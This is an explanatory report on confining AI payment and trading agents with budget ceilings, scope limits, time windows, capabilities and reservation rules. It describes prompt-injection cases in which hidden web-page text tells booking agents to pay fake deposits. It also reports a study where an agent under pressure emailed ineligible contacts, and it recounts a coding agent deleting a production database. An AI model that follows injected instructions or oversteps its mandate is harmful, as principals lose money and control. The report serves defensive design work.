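# Sandboxing AI agents that handle money: budget ceilings, scope limits and time windows

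## How AI agents came to handle money, and what a mandate is

An AI agent that handles money is a program, built around a language model, that can make payments or place trades for someone else. That person can give it a card number or a brokerage login, which lets it use everything in the account. Alternatively, they can set up a bounded financial environment, in which the agent receives a fixed sum for stated purposes and a stated time, and has no access to anything else. The idea comes from computing, where programmers have long run untrusted software in a sandbox, an environment in which a program can use only the resources its operator has given it.

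### From answering questions to paying

A large language model (LLM) on its own takes in text and produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by running it in a loop and giving it descriptions of tools, such as a web search, a file editor or a checkout form, along with the format for calling each one. When the model's output contains a call in that format, the surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model produces its next output from this longer text. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the program stops it. A payment is another tool call, so a model that could only compare fares can also buy the ticket once somebody connects a payment tool, with no change to the model.

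Such a tool can handle money in several ways. The most familiar is paying by card. An agent can type a card number into a checkout page as a person would, though newer consumer products keep the real number hidden from it. In ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI released in November 2026, the card network issues a payment token for each approved purchase, with its own card number, security code and expiry date, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. A company's agent may instead order bank transfers through the bank's programming interface. Or it may use a wallet of stablecoins, which are digital tokens that their issuers try to keep at the value of a currency such as the dollar. The wallet is software that holds a cryptographic key, and whoever controls the key can move the tokens. An agent can also trade shares or other financial instruments by sending orders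 through a broker's programming interface.

Finance has used automation for decades. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026), a chapter from University College London, argues that LLM agents are new because they are less tied to a particular institution or strategy. A conventional trading algorithm follows one strategy inside one institution, under that institution's risk controls. An LLM agent can take an open-ended instruction and combine services from many suppliers, buying data from one and execution from another.

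In *SoK*, a preprint security survey, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "autonomous financial agent" for LLM software that holds assets or payment credentials, plans and executes transactions itself, deals with outside systems, and needs no human approval for each transaction. Most consumer products available in late 2026 do need that approval, so they don't qualify. Gong's test is whether something can start an economic transaction under delegated authority, so even a simple script that controls a wallet may count. Gong's test is better for setting limits, because a spending limit has to hold against anything that can move money, however capable it is.

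### Why a payment is unlike a line of code

Developers already had sandboxes for agents that write code, and these were the obvious thing to reuse for agents that handle money. In *Harness Engineering for Financial Intelligence* (2026), the payments vendor FluxA, writing as fluxapay, argues that those sandboxes rest on assumptions that fail for money: that failures show up before the code is deployed, can be reversed afterwards, and do only limited damage. A mistaken payment triggers no compiler error. It can have the correct format, a real recipient and a sufficient balance, and still be for the wrong thing.

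Whether a payment or trade can be reversed depends on settlement, the moment at which it becomes final. A stablecoin transfer settles on a blockchain, usually within minutes, and has no intermediary to reverse it. A card payment can be reversed through a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank recovers the money from the merchant after a dispute. Abhijeet Ramesh, a product executive at Visa, said in Mynavi News' *Visaに聞く「エージェンティックコマース」の現在地* (2026) that existing chargeback rules can deal with, for example, an agent that buys shoes in the wrong colour. FluxA counters that chargebacks are slow and contested. An agent that makes a mistaken trade can sell what it bought, but only at whatever price the market then offers. So not all payments are irreversible, but some are final at once, and an agent with several ways to pay may use one of those. Coding agents can do permanent damage too, for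 instance by deleting a live database.

The number of payments also changes. A person buying something knows the amount and the payee before paying, but an agent may find partway through a task that it needs a paid dataset, then forty calls to a paid service, then an hour of rented computing. FluxA describes this spending as frequent, small, spread over many payees and impossible to list in advance. The company sells tools for this kind of spending, but the card industry expects something similar. According to MarketBeat's *Mastercard Sees Healthy Q4 Spending, but Stronger Dollar Adds Revenue Headwind*, Devin Corr, head of investor relations at Mastercard, told a conference that agents could generate more transactions by splitting one shopping basket across several merchants.

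Attackers can also exploit agents through prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. A shopping agent constantly reads pages written by strangers, and the model receives those pages in the same stream of text as its owner's request. Suppose a hotel listing contains a line, invisible to human visitors, telling booking agents to pay a $300 "verification deposit" to a named account. If the agent complies, the payment comes from the right software with genuine credentials, so it will pass a fraud check that verifies the payer's identity. To catch it, a bank would have to determine whether the payment fits what the owner asked for, which is much harder.

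### Approving a transaction and approving a task

One response is to have a person approve every payment, as ChatGPT Wallet does. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check on every purchase. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*, the user sees the merchant, items, total and selected card, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan before the agent can pay. Each approval therefore covers a single payment, and the user knows the payee and amount in advance.

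Approving each payment works well for a pair of shoes but badly for the forty service calls, because a person who must scan a fingerprint forty times will either stop reading the screen or stop using the agent. The alternative is to approve the task and let the agent make the payments it requires. FluxA gives the example of booking a flight within a budget, which might take an agent five transactions or fifty. The person then makes the decision before anyone knows what the payments will be, so something has to take the place of their judgement while the agent works.

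A mandate is a machine-readable grant of authority that specifies how much an agent may spend, on what, with whom and until when. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and whose money it uses. Gong stresses that the legal principal remains human or institutional no matter how much of the work software does.

The mandate matters more when people check the agent less often. Mao and colleagues sort financial agents into four levels. At level 0 the software only advises. At level 1 it carries out pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. At level 2 it acts across a broad range within a policy that people review from time to time. At level 3 people only set goals and constraints, so those constraints are the only safeguard against a bad decision.

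### The mandate as a sandbox

FluxA's phrase "the mandate is the sandbox" compares mandates to file permissions. An operating system can let a program read from one folder and write to another, while hiding every other file. Within those folders, the program works freely. FluxA proposes that the mandate should likewise be the agent's only financial access, instead of the usual arrangement of giving the agent an account and then adding rules about how to use it. In this comparison, the wallet corresponds to the file system and each payment to a write operation, which the system validates before committing it.

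Three limits mark out the space:

- A budget ceiling is the most that may be spent or put at risk under one mandate.
- A scope limit restricts the actions, payees, goods, instruments or purposes that the mandate covers.
- A time window is the period in which the mandate is valid, or over which a repeating limit is counted.

FluxA is building the system it recommends, and its post offers an argument and some worked examples, but no trials, error rates or customer figures. The comparison with an operating system also fits budget ceilings and time windows better than scope limits. An operating system can tell from a file's path whether the file is inside the permitted folder, and a payment system can check an amount against a ceiling or a date against a deadline just as mechanically. But a $400 charge has no equivalent of a file path to show that it is for travel, so FluxA would use software,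 including a second model, to judge whether each payment fits the stated purpose. FluxA calls budgets "hard walls" and purpose a soft boundary within them.

This idea is not specific to FluxA's product. Computer scientists have an older name for this kind of grant, a capability, which is an unforgeable token that names a resource and permits a stated use of it. The trade publication PYMNTS suggests in *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) that corporate agents may need money less than they need permission to spend it. On that view, a company's treasury keeps its funds in one place and authorizes software to create approved obligations. A principal can bound an agent by moving a fixed sum into a separate account, or by leaving the money where it is and limiting what the agent may draw. The second is more convenient, but it exposes the whole balance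 if the limit is faulty.

### A flight to Tokyo and a $10,000 account

This report uses two cases throughout. In the first, adapted from FluxA's example, a principal tells an agent to "book a flight to Tokyo under $2,000 this week". This instruction contains all three limits: a ceiling of $2,000, a scope of travel (or more narrowly, a flight to one city), and a window of the current week. But a mandate must also settle details that ordinary English leaves open. "This week" could mean that the agent must book within the week or that the principal wants to fly within it. FluxA reads it as the period in which the authority is valid. A person would ask which was meant, but software that enforces the mandate needs a specific date and hour.

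The second case is a trading agent. Its principal has put $10,000 into a separate brokerage account and connected the agent to the broker's order interface, with instructions to trade a short list of shares and funds for a month. If the agent buys shares for $10,000 and sells them for $9,700, it has placed orders worth $19,700 and lost $300, before fees. It can also lose money while doing nothing, because prices move. If the broker lends to the account, the losses can exceed $10,000. The budget ceiling, scope limits and time window therefore need more careful definition for this agent than for the one buying a ticket. A list of permitted shares limits what the agent holds but not how often it trades, and at the end of the month it may still hold shares that someone has to sell.

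### How far such agents are in use in late 2026

By early December 2026, AI agents that make payments had reached the public, mostly under tight restrictions. ChatGPT Wallet opened on 13 November to adult subscribers of OpenAI's Pro plan in the United States, through "dots", the company's always-on agents. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set "spending limits, categories or time periods", in the words of Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). These closely match the budget ceilings, scope limits and time windows this report covers, but the first release does not include them, as Hindustan Times noted.

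Walmart has gone further towards a mandate. According to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, it announced Agent Profiles in October, to launch within a month. A customer can register each agent separately and either approve every purchase or set a cap, such as $50, $100 or $200. The cap is a budget ceiling, and the profile's scope is at most one retailer's goods. The customer can delete the profile at any time.

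Other firms are shutting agents out. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents. UA.News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for purchases via AI agents*, citing CNBC, reports that United Airlines has said it will keep them out of its booking systems, so even with a perfect mandate the Tokyo agent could be unable to book with one of the airlines. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab block unauthorised third-party agents from moving customers' funds, though this report comes from a small news site and deserves some caution.

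Accounts of how much agents buy differ. Ramesh told Mynavi News that agents' purchases had begun to appear on Visa's network and were already too large to ignore, whereas six months earlier hardly any had reached payment because agents could not use merchants' checkout pages. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, spoke of "early days" and said the numbers were rising weekly but not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. Corr later described the activity as not yet material. Both companies sell services for these purchases and gain from making the volume sound large, so Mastercard's lower assessment is more believable. The research firm eMarketer forecast that agents would complete $1.44 billion of American retail sales from end to end in 2026, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). That is about a tenth of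 one per cent of American online retail, which exceeds a trillion dollars a year. Digiday also cites a survey by Okta, which sells identity software, in which 31 per cent of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without review and 67 per cent said they were unlikely to.

There is less evidence on trading agents, and it is older. Gong cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 55 per cent of reported uses of AI at British financial firms involved some automated decision-making, though few were fully autonomous. He expects agents to trade first in decentralised finance, the blockchain-based markets where a program with a wallet can trade without opening an account. A regulated broker requires someone to pass identity checks and accept liability first. Mao and colleagues reviewed the payment protocols meant for such agents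 as of early 2026 and found that most were still drafts or early deployments.

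## Resources that are absent and resources that are forbidden

FluxA's claim that everything outside a mandate "doesn't exist from the agent's perspective" is literally false, because any large language model's training data covers savings accounts and credit cards, but it is useful as a claim about credentials. A credential is whatever a bank, broker or blockchain accepts as proof that a request may go ahead, such as a card number, a password, a logged-in browser session or a cryptographic key. A resource is absent for an agent if the agent holds no credential that reaches it and no program or person will use one at the agent's request. A resource is forbidden if such a credential is within reach but a rule prohibits its use.

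The condition about other programs matters because many agents never handle credentials themselves. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), distinguish permission, which covers what a program can do to a resource directly, from authority, which also covers the effects it can bring about through other programs. If a payment tool hides a company's card number from the agent but charges the card whenever the agent asks, the agent still has authority over the entire card.

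### Four ways to keep an agent to $2,000

Suppose the principal in the Tokyo example has $18,000 in a current account. While comparing fares, the agent opens a page with a hidden instruction for booking agents to pay a $5,000 "fare guarantee" to a named account, and the model tries to follow it. Whether the payment goes through depends on how the principal has imposed the $2,000 limit.

The simplest method is an instruction in the prompt. The agent has the principal's debit card number and a sentence telling it to spend at most $2,000, on flights only. If the model follows the hidden line instead, nothing else stops the payment. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that 14 let users write some kind of policy. Users usually write these policies in ordinary language, which the same model must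 interpret and obey, and the researchers consider this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

A developer can instead put a check in the agent's own code. Every payment goes through a function that compares the amount with $2,000 before using the card, so the $5,000 request fails whatever the model concludes. But the card number is stored in the same program. An agent that has a browser and can read its own configuration files could find the number and type it into a checkout page without calling the function. If it can edit its own code, it could change the limit to $20,000. The check works only if the agent can't use the card any other way.

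An outside service can also refuse the payment. The card's issuer, which has restricted the card to airline purchases of up to $2,000, declines a request for $5,000. The agent can't change this by altering its own code, so the issuer is an enforcement point, a component that can stop a transaction that breaks a limit. However, the card still draws on the $18,000 account. The full balance is exposed if somebody entered the limit as $20,000 by mistake, or if the agent can also order bank transfers, which the card restriction doesn't cover.

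Finally, the principal can move $2,000 into a prepaid account and give the agent a credential for that account alone. The $5,000 request then fails for lack of funds, and no error in a spending rule can expose the other $16,000. But if the amount in the hidden line had been $1,900, the payment would have gone through. The rest of the balance is absent, but the agent can still pay anyone. Restricting the card to particular airlines would help, but the issuer would enforce that by refusing payments, so other payees would be forbidden rather than absent. The agent also can't buy a $2,040 ticket that the principal would gladly have paid for.

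FluxA presents its mandates as the no-access arrangement, but its design also relies on refusing purchases. In its example, an agent with a travel mandate tries to buy a $400 software subscription. A validator, which includes a list of banned categories such as gift cards and gambling, blocks the purchase and returns an explanation. The software seller is therefore present but forbidden. Only the money above the budget ceiling could be absent, and only if the agent's wallet holds no more than the ceiling.

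Absence also depends on refusal, since a bank must still turn away an agent that asks for money from an account without the right credential. But the bank's refusal is more reliable than a limit that one principal recently wrote for one agent and nobody has tested. The bank applies its rule about credentials to every account, and its customers would soon notice if the rule stopped working.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

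*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave the classic statement of the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should run with only the powers its task requires. Ordinary computers routinely violate this principle. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game, but runs with all the powers of the person playing it. It could therefore search their email and sell what it found.

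Solitaire's surplus power is ambient authority, meaning power a program has because of the account it runs under, whether or not the task needs it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines authority as ambient when a program exercises it without having to select it. The paper describes a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to enter. A browser logged in to a bank works this way. When an agent clicks "send", the bank treats the request as its customer's, whatever text led the agent to click.

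The alternative is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder called an unforgeable "ticket" and which combines the name of a resource with permission to use it. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that show the difference. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names, and since the user might have named any file, the program needs access to all of the user's files. `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` produces the same copy, but the user's command interpreter opens both files first and passes them on already open, so the copying program could do its job with no other access. Giving an agent a token for one payment to an airline, instead of a bank login and the airline's name, is like using `cat` instead of `cp`.

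Ambient authority can do damage even when the program holding it is honest and free of bugs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded statistics in a file called STAT in the directory SYSX, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered BILL, the file in SYSX that held Tymshare's billing records. The operating system let the compiler open BILL because it had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

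Hardy shows that the obvious repairs fail. The compiler can't reject files in other directories, because users have good reasons to name them. It can't reject SYSX, because someone with legitimate access might want output there, and the name did not exist when the programmers wrote that code. Banning BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. The conditions for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

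Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and no way to keep them apart. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for STAT, and the user would supply another for the debugging file. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for that file to give the compiler, so the compiler would need no rule about BILL.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a preprint, describes how an AI agent could make the same error with money. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service recognises the caller and pays. The service has no way to detect that the request came from a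 stranger's email.

Researchers disagree about whether to call every such case a confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines a confused deputy as an agent that accesses a resource it is permitted to access but its user is not. An assistant meets this definition when an employee gets it to reveal salaries the employee may not see, and so does Hardy's compiler. The Tokyo agent doesn't, because the user who started the task is entitled to spend from the account. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes any agent whose legitimate authority an attacker redirects through injected text. The broader definition fits payments better, because the orders often come from whoever wrote a web page, who has no right to the money.

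Capabilities help an AI agent less than they helped Hardy's compiler, whose fixed code would use one capability for statistics and the other for debugging. If an agent holds one capability for a travel budget and another for office supplies, a model's output determines which one it uses, and injected text can influence that output. Giving the agent only one of the two capabilities removes the choice.

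Payment credentials are also easy to copy. Miller and colleagues point out that most capability systems keep capabilities separate from ordinary data, so being able to send text doesn't let a program send a capability. Card numbers and wallet keys are strings of characters, so a model that has read one can include it in an email, and anyone who receives it can use it. A credential like this behaves like a capability only if it stays out of the model's text, or if the service accepting it also checks who is presenting it.

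### The argument from absence

The case for bounded environments rests on a short argument:

1. An agent can misuse only authority that it holds.
2. A task needs little authority.
3. So a principal who grants only what the task needs bounds the misuse.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but it can be hard to determine what a program "holds". Miller and Shapiro explain that in a pure capability system "only connectivity begets connectivity", meaning that a program gains access only through something it can already reach. If no chain of links connects a program to an account, none can arise later. We can therefore follow the links outward to find the most a program could ever reach, without predicting what it will do. This suits language models, whose behaviour is hard to predict. The method is cautious. It can show that a program will never reach a resource or that it might,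 but not that it will.

An agent on the open internet has many links, and some lead to new money. It might earn money, for instance by generating a blockchain wallet, which requires nobody's consent, and receiving payments there. It might borrow, through a pay-later option at a checkout or a loan from a broker, and leave the principal with a debt larger than the original grant. It might also ask for more, for instance by telling someone with access to the full $18,000 that fares have risen and requesting another $600. In the theory's terms, a person who answers an agent's messages is a link to everything that person controls. Designers create this link on purpose when they provide for escalation, in which the agent hands a decision that exceeds its authority back to a person. The premise holds if "authority it holds" includes whatever the agent can obtain in these ways, but the principal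 then has to block each route or count it towards the limit.

It is easier to argue that a task needs little authority once the task is over. By then, the Tokyo agent will have paid one airline and perhaps a seat fee. Beforehand, nobody knows which airline it will be, whether the site will add a charge for foreign cards, or whether the cheapest route needs two tickets from different sellers. Wang and colleagues argue that users can't list every permission in advance because new sub-goals appear during the work and conditions change. A principal can grant extra permissions at the start or add them whenever the agent gets stuck. Added permissions are rarely removed, because products offer an "always allow" button but no systematic way to reduce permissions afterwards. Wang and colleagues cite Replit's AI coding agent, which deleted a production database in July 2025. They attribute the deletion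 to a sandbox that allowed writing to live systems during development work.

Some tasks require a lot of authority, no matter how carefully they are planned. The trading agent with $10,000 can't do its job unless it can put most of that money at risk whenever it chooses. Keeping the principal's other accounts out of the sandbox still protects them, but it does little to protect the $10,000.

Even if both premises hold, a list of small grants can understate what an agent can do, because the agent can combine them. For example, an agent that can add payees to an address book and pay anyone in it can pay anybody, though either power alone is safe enough. A principal therefore has to examine the grants together. The number of pairs to check grows quickly, from 28 with eight powers to 55 with eleven, and there are also combinations of three or more.

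The conclusion also covers only how much misuse can occur, and misuse within the grant remains possible. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a preprint on agents that pass work to other agents, includes a proof of this limit for information leaks. If an agent may send data to a destination that outsiders can observe, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of the data can prevent a leak there. For the Tokyo agent, the argument supports only the claim that a hidden line on a web page can cost the principal at most $2,000, provided that the agent can't borrow, refunds return to the prepaid account, and a person properly reads any request for more money.

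### What the model still knows

Leaving a resource out of an agent's sandbox limits what the agent can do but doesn't remove its information about the resource. A program in a file sandbox may have no sign that other files exist, but a language model can infer from its training that people with $2,000 for a flight usually have more money elsewhere. It may also have read an email where the principal mentions a savings account. It can't spend from that account, but it can ask for access or tell an attacker which bank to impersonate.

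In Miller and Shapiro's model, access to data depends on knowledge, not permission, so a program that works out someone's private key has access to it. An agent has no practical hope of guessing a well-made key, but it may come across one. If a principal forwards a booking confirmation that includes a full card number, the agent can now reach an account that was previously absent. The principal's choice of what the agent may read is therefore part of the financial boundary.

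Knowing that other accounts exist can also help an agent. If it finds only $2,300 fares, it can tell its principal how much more the trip would cost than its budget allows. If it didn't know more money existed, it might report that the trip was impossible or book something worse.

### Simulated tests

Few researchers have compared these arrangements by experiment. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026), a preprint from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tests how closely an agent keeps to its limits with and without a written instruction. The agent sends emails, not payments, for Meridian Bay Capital, a fictional Hong Kong wealth firm with 38 staff and 415 synthetic contact records. Its job is to send quarterly performance updates to existing clients who count as professional investors and have consented to marketing. In the version of the database used for the main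 comparison, only 14 people qualify.

Voroshilov ran the agent on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 15 times in each of two configurations. One stated the task and its three conditions in a single sentence. The other said only that the agent "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". In both, a simulated manager sent up to six messages complaining that the agent had reached too few people. In the strongest, the manager told it to use what was in the system and do what it could, but the manager never lifted a condition or named an ineligible group.

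The agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when the conditions were written down and in 13 of 15 when they were not. In the worst run without them, it emailed 220 people. Voroshilov's abstract reports two breaches for the written conditions, but those runs used only three of the manager's messages, so four is the fair number to compare with 13. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about once in 400 such experiments. Writing the conditions down therefore helped a great deal in this setting, but the agent still breached them in about a quarter of the runs. It also searched for ineligible contacts at least once in all 15 runs with written conditions, even when it emailed none of them.

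Voroshilov then added controls to the vague configuration. One stopped the search tool from returning ineligible contacts, which for the agent is close to making them absent. Another checked each email against the authorised purpose just before sending. With these controls, a written purpose and a log, the agent retrieved no ineligible contacts in 15 runs and usually reached all 14 clients, in 19 to 25 steps. With only the final check and the log, it retrieved ineligible contacts in every run and tried to email them between two and twelve times. The check stopped every attempt, but the runs took 38 to 51 steps, and in two of them the agent reached nobody.

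So refusal prevented the harm as completely as restricted access did, but wasted more work. It is unclear how much of that difference came from the restricted search, because Voroshilov never tested it without the written purpose. Zero breaches in 15 runs is also consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to 18 per cent. He invented the firm and the manager's messages, scored the results alone, and discloses a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance. He checked only one other model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in two runs that a step limit cut short. He fairly calls the study an existence proof, since it shows that an agent can exceed unwritten limits under ordinary pressure but does not measure how often real agents do.

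*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026), a preprint from Virginia Tech, compares ambient authority directly with capabilities. In its system, the agent has no standing credential for its tools. Whenever the model proposes a tool call, a separate policy engine decides whether to issue a signed token, and a gateway checks the token before the call goes through. The token specifies the agent, the session, the action, the resource, the declared purpose, an expiry time and the number of permitted calls. If the agent passes a token to another agent, the new token can't grant more than the old one. The engine also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and drops by 30 per cent with each suspicious event. After three in a row, the score is 0.27 and the engine revokes all the agent's tokens.

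In the banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and permits one transfer. The recipient must be supported by a source that the policy's author has marked as trusted, such as the user's own request, so an account number found only in a stranger's message fails. Each token's "budget" limits the number of calls, and the policy language has no field for a maximum sum of money. A principal who wanted a $2,000 ceiling would have to enforce it elsewhere. AgentCap combines two of the four arrangements, with an outside service that can refuse each request and an agent that holds nothing between requests.

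Suresh and Gao tested the mechanism in small scripted scenarios. For a task that needed four of eight available capabilities, AgentCap issued four, while ambient authority would have given the agent all eight. In another scenario, an injected prompt led to three malicious calls. Ambient authority let all three through, while AgentCap blocked them and completed the legitimate work. A simpler scheme that limited only a token's lifetime and number of calls admitted eight calls before its allowance ran out. Similarly, a spending limit that caps only time and quantity lets an attacker's requests through until the cap is reached.

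Suresh and Gao also tested AgentCap on two public collections of prompt-injection attacks. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel and office tasks, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 45.6 per cent of the time without AgentCap and 5.1 per cent with it. For the newer GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 33.2 per cent to zero. On the other collection, InjecAgent, it fell from 23.2 to 8.6 per cent for GPT-4o and from 12.0 per cent to zero for GPT-5.4. The share of harmless tasks that the agents completed also fell, by 3 to 12 percentage points. They ran each test only once, so the smaller differences could be noise. Some of the attacks that still succeeded were meant only to make the model write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used details that the policy didn't protect.

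Small tests tell us more about a gate like this than about a model's obedience. A model may follow an instruction in one run and ignore it in the next, so it takes many runs to estimate how often it fails. AgentCap's gate always gives the same answer to the same call in the same state, so a single trial can show that it blocks that call. It is still uncertain whether the policy covers the calls that will matter.

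The benchmarks favoured AgentCap here, because Suresh and Gao wrote its policies after reading descriptions of the tasks the agent would face. They also tested Progent, a rival system in which the model writes its own restrictions for each task. GPT-4o completed 78 per cent of the harmless AgentDojo tasks under AgentCap and 68 per cent under Progent, whose restrictions often blocked legitimate calls that the model had not anticipated. Even though Suresh and Gao knew the tasks in advance, two rules in AgentCap's eight-capability policy for customer service contradicted each other, so no agent could obtain the capability to delete a customer's record. Their analysis software found the error, and they had to correct a similar one in the banking policy.

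## Budget ceilings

A principal who tells an agent to spend "at most $2,000" could mean $2,000 per payment, per week or in total, and these limits permit very different losses. The software that applies the limit also needs a rule for counting payments that are still pending or that end up costing more than the price the agent saw.

### What each kind of ceiling misses

A total ceiling, B, limits how much an agent can spend under one mandate. A per-transaction ceiling, p, limits each payment, and a per-period ceiling, D, limits total spending in each day, week or month.

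A per-transaction ceiling alone doesn't limit total spending. An agent that may pay up to $50 at a time can spend $5,000 in a hundred payments, which might take a program a minute. A dishonest seller can also collect $150 from it by sending three $50 bills. Capping only the number of payments doesn't limit the total either, because each payment could be any size.

A per-period ceiling limits the rate of spending. At $200 a day, an agent can spend $6,000 in 30 days, and the total has no maximum if the mandate has no end date. If the count resets at midnight, the agent can also spend $400 within a few minutes, $200 just before the reset and $200 just after.

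A total ceiling limits overall spending, but a single bad payment, like the $1,900 "fare guarantee" in the Tokyo example, can use up nearly the whole budget.

When a mandate has a total ceiling B, a daily ceiling D and a per-payment ceiling p, the most an agent can spend in n payments over k days is the smallest of B, k × D and n × p. Suppose B is $1,000, D is $200, p is $50, and the mandate lasts 30 days. The agent can still lose the whole $1,000, as it could under the total ceiling alone, but it would need at least 20 payments spread over at least five days. The smaller limits give the principal time to notice, which helps only if someone checks the account.

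Several limits can also together allow more spending than the principal expects. *AESP* (2026), a preprint, describes a payment protocol for agents that checks each request against per-transaction, daily, weekly and monthly limits. The protocol keeps a separate total for each digital currency and never converts between them, so $1,000 limits on two dollar stablecoins allow $2,000 of spending. An agent can also have several policies, and a payment goes through if any one of them permits it. If a principal adds a policy with a $100 daily limit but forgets to remove an old one with a $500 daily limit, the agent can still spend $500 a day.

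### The reservation rule

The simplest way to enforce a total ceiling, B, is to record the amount spent so far, S, and allow a new payment, a, only if S + a ≤ B. For example, the policy engine in *APEX* (2026), a preprint on agents that pay for access to online services, adds up the day's settled or consumed payments and blocks any request that would take the total over the daily budget. As written, the rule does not count payments that the engine has approved but not yet recorded.

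That omission matters when two requests arrive together. Suppose the ceiling is $100, the agent has already spent $60, and two parts of it each ask to pay $30 at the same moment. The program checks one request and finds that 60 + 30 = 90, which is within the ceiling. The payment takes a few seconds to complete, so S is still $60 when the program checks the other request, and the result is again 90. Both payments go through, and total spending is $120. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which steps finish first.

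The remedy is a reservation, an amount that the program sets aside before an action and replaces with the true cost afterwards. If R is the sum of all current reservations, the rule has three steps:

1. When the agent asks to spend a, check whether S + R + a ≤ B. If not, refuse.
2. If the request fits, add a to R, and only then send the payment.
3. When the true cost is known, take a out of R and add the true cost to S. If the payment has definitely failed, take a out of R and leave S alone.

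With the same figures, one $30 request passes because 60 + 0 + 30 = 90, and R becomes $30. For the other request, the sum is now 60 + 30 + 30 = 120, so the program refuses it.

The program must check the budget and reserve the money in one indivisible operation. If it can check a second request after approving the first but before updating R, both checks use R = 0 and the race returns. Databases offer transactions for this purpose. In *AESP*, a single component checks the budget and reserves the money before it handles any other request.

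A refusal under this rule may be temporary, and an agent that treats it as final may miss a purchase that the program would later allow. Suppose the Tokyo agent reserves $1,700 for a ticket and, before the airline has confirmed the charge, asks for $350 to pay for baggage and seats. The program refuses because the total would be $2,050. The airline then charges $1,640, and the program replaces the reservation with that figure. If the agent asks for the $350 again, the program approves it because the total is now $1,990.

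*Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026), a preprint about a system that records and limits what agents do, proves that the rule keeps S + R from ever exceeding B, provided that every estimate exactly matches the true cost and no reservation disappears before its payment completes. S + R starts at zero, which is below B. A new reservation can't push it above B, because the program has just checked. Settling a payment replaces a reservation with an equal cost, so the sum stays the same, and releasing a reservation only lowers it. In tests of simultaneous requests against a shared database, none of the 122 groups that kept their reservations broke an exact limit.

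### The Token Budgets study

Agents do overspend, though nobody knows how often. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, collects 63 confirmed reports from 2023 to 2026 of agents running up unintended bills. The bills were for calls to language models, which providers charge for by the token (a word or part of a word), so the study doesn't cover agents that buy goods. The largest loss Khan singles out was about $2,150, and another user lost $235 in four days.

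Khan selected open-source agent projects with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity, that either offered a budget setting or had a user report with a complaint about runaway costs in its title. Khan then searched the projects' reports for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", found 167 candidates, and kept 110 from 21 projects. These include the 63 confirmed overruns, and the rest are mostly requests for a budget feature or admissions by developers that one was missing or broken.

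This method finds overruns by looking where people complain about them, so it can't show what share of agents overspend, and Khan doesn't claim that it does. As a check, Khan examined 20 agent projects chosen by popularity alone and found relevant reports in 12, which suggests the problem isn't confined to a few badly made tools. But only one person classified those reports, and a single complaint was enough to count a project among the 12, even if it had many thousands of users.

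Khan also reproduced the race with live calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call had an estimated cost of 31 units and a true cost of 23. With an unsynchronised counter, all three sub-agents checked the budget before any had recorded a cost. They spent 69 units between them and exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. Khan then added a lock, which makes the other sub-agents wait while one checks the budget and reserves part of it. With the lock, they did not exceed the budget in any of 30 runs.

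The abstract reports this result for "three disciplined alternatives", but the results table lists four, and only the locked counter is an informative test of the race condition. Of the other three, one split the budget into shares of 20 units, less than the estimate for a single call, so it refused all the work. Another raised the budget to 100 units, which three 23-unit calls can't exceed even if the program miscounts. The third used a prompt so short that three calls would have cost only 3 units in total. The model's settings also made the runs nearly identical, so the result of 30 out of 30 confirms that the fault exists but doesn't measure how often it would occur elsewhere.

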